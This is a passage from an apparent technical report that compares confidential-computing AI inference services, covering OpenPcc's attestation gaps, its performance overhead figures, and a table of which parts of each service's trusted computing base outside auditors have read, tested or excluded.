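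The user's computer also accepts a processor whose firmware status is "OutOfDate", so it could accept a machine that still has TDX flaws Intel has already fixed. Although *OpenPcc* states that the client checks the firmware, kernel and application, its description of the prototype names only the measurement of the virtual firmware. If the client checks nothing else, a provider might be able to replace the serving engine without changing the measurement it checks. Both problems should be fairly easy to fix, and people can find them because the design is public.

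The hardware protections slow the system modestly. The developers compared it with an otherwise similar service that had the protections turned off. Across 16 combinations of question length and group size, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.7 per cent. The largest increase was 28.9 per cent, for a single short question that required little computation from the model. After the first token, the system produced text about 3.8 per cent more slowly at the median.

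Getting a new attestation takes about two seconds, but many requests can share it. If N requests use the same attestation, the average cost in milliseconds is

2,032 / N + 1.53

This is just over two seconds for one request and about 22 milliseconds for 100. The developers tested one small model on one GPU, so these results do not show how the design would perform with a model that needs several GPUs.

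*OpenPcc* gives its own design full marks for all seven properties in its comparison, including reproducible builds and separation of trust. Its table also gives Google full marks for separation of trust, but its text criticises Google for controlling both the service and the root of trust. NCC Group's account of Borg Prime supports that criticism.

### How much of each TCB has had a check

None of the sources for these services provides a line count, so the table lists the parts of each TCB that people have read or tested, not the percentage covered. "Unknown" means that the published accounts do not show whether anyone did the work. Someone may have done it privately.

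| | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of TCB examined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Read by outside auditors | Frontend server; connection library; some log and access rules | App code for attestation and anonymity; server programs; startup code and kernel settings | Unknown | Unknown |
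| Tested | Three programs' behaviour after a crash, over a shared screen | Virtual machines under modified hypervisors; random inputs from the host | Unknown | Speed |
| Proved | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Excluded from the audits | AMD platform; phone apps; code of the protocol between servers | AMD and NVIDIA firmware and drivers; much of the inference stack; other dependencies | Unknown | No outside audit reported |
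| Open to any outsider | Hashes of programs | Images of the virtual machines, but no complete rebuild | Promised: all binaries and research tools | Source code and rebuild, according to the developers |
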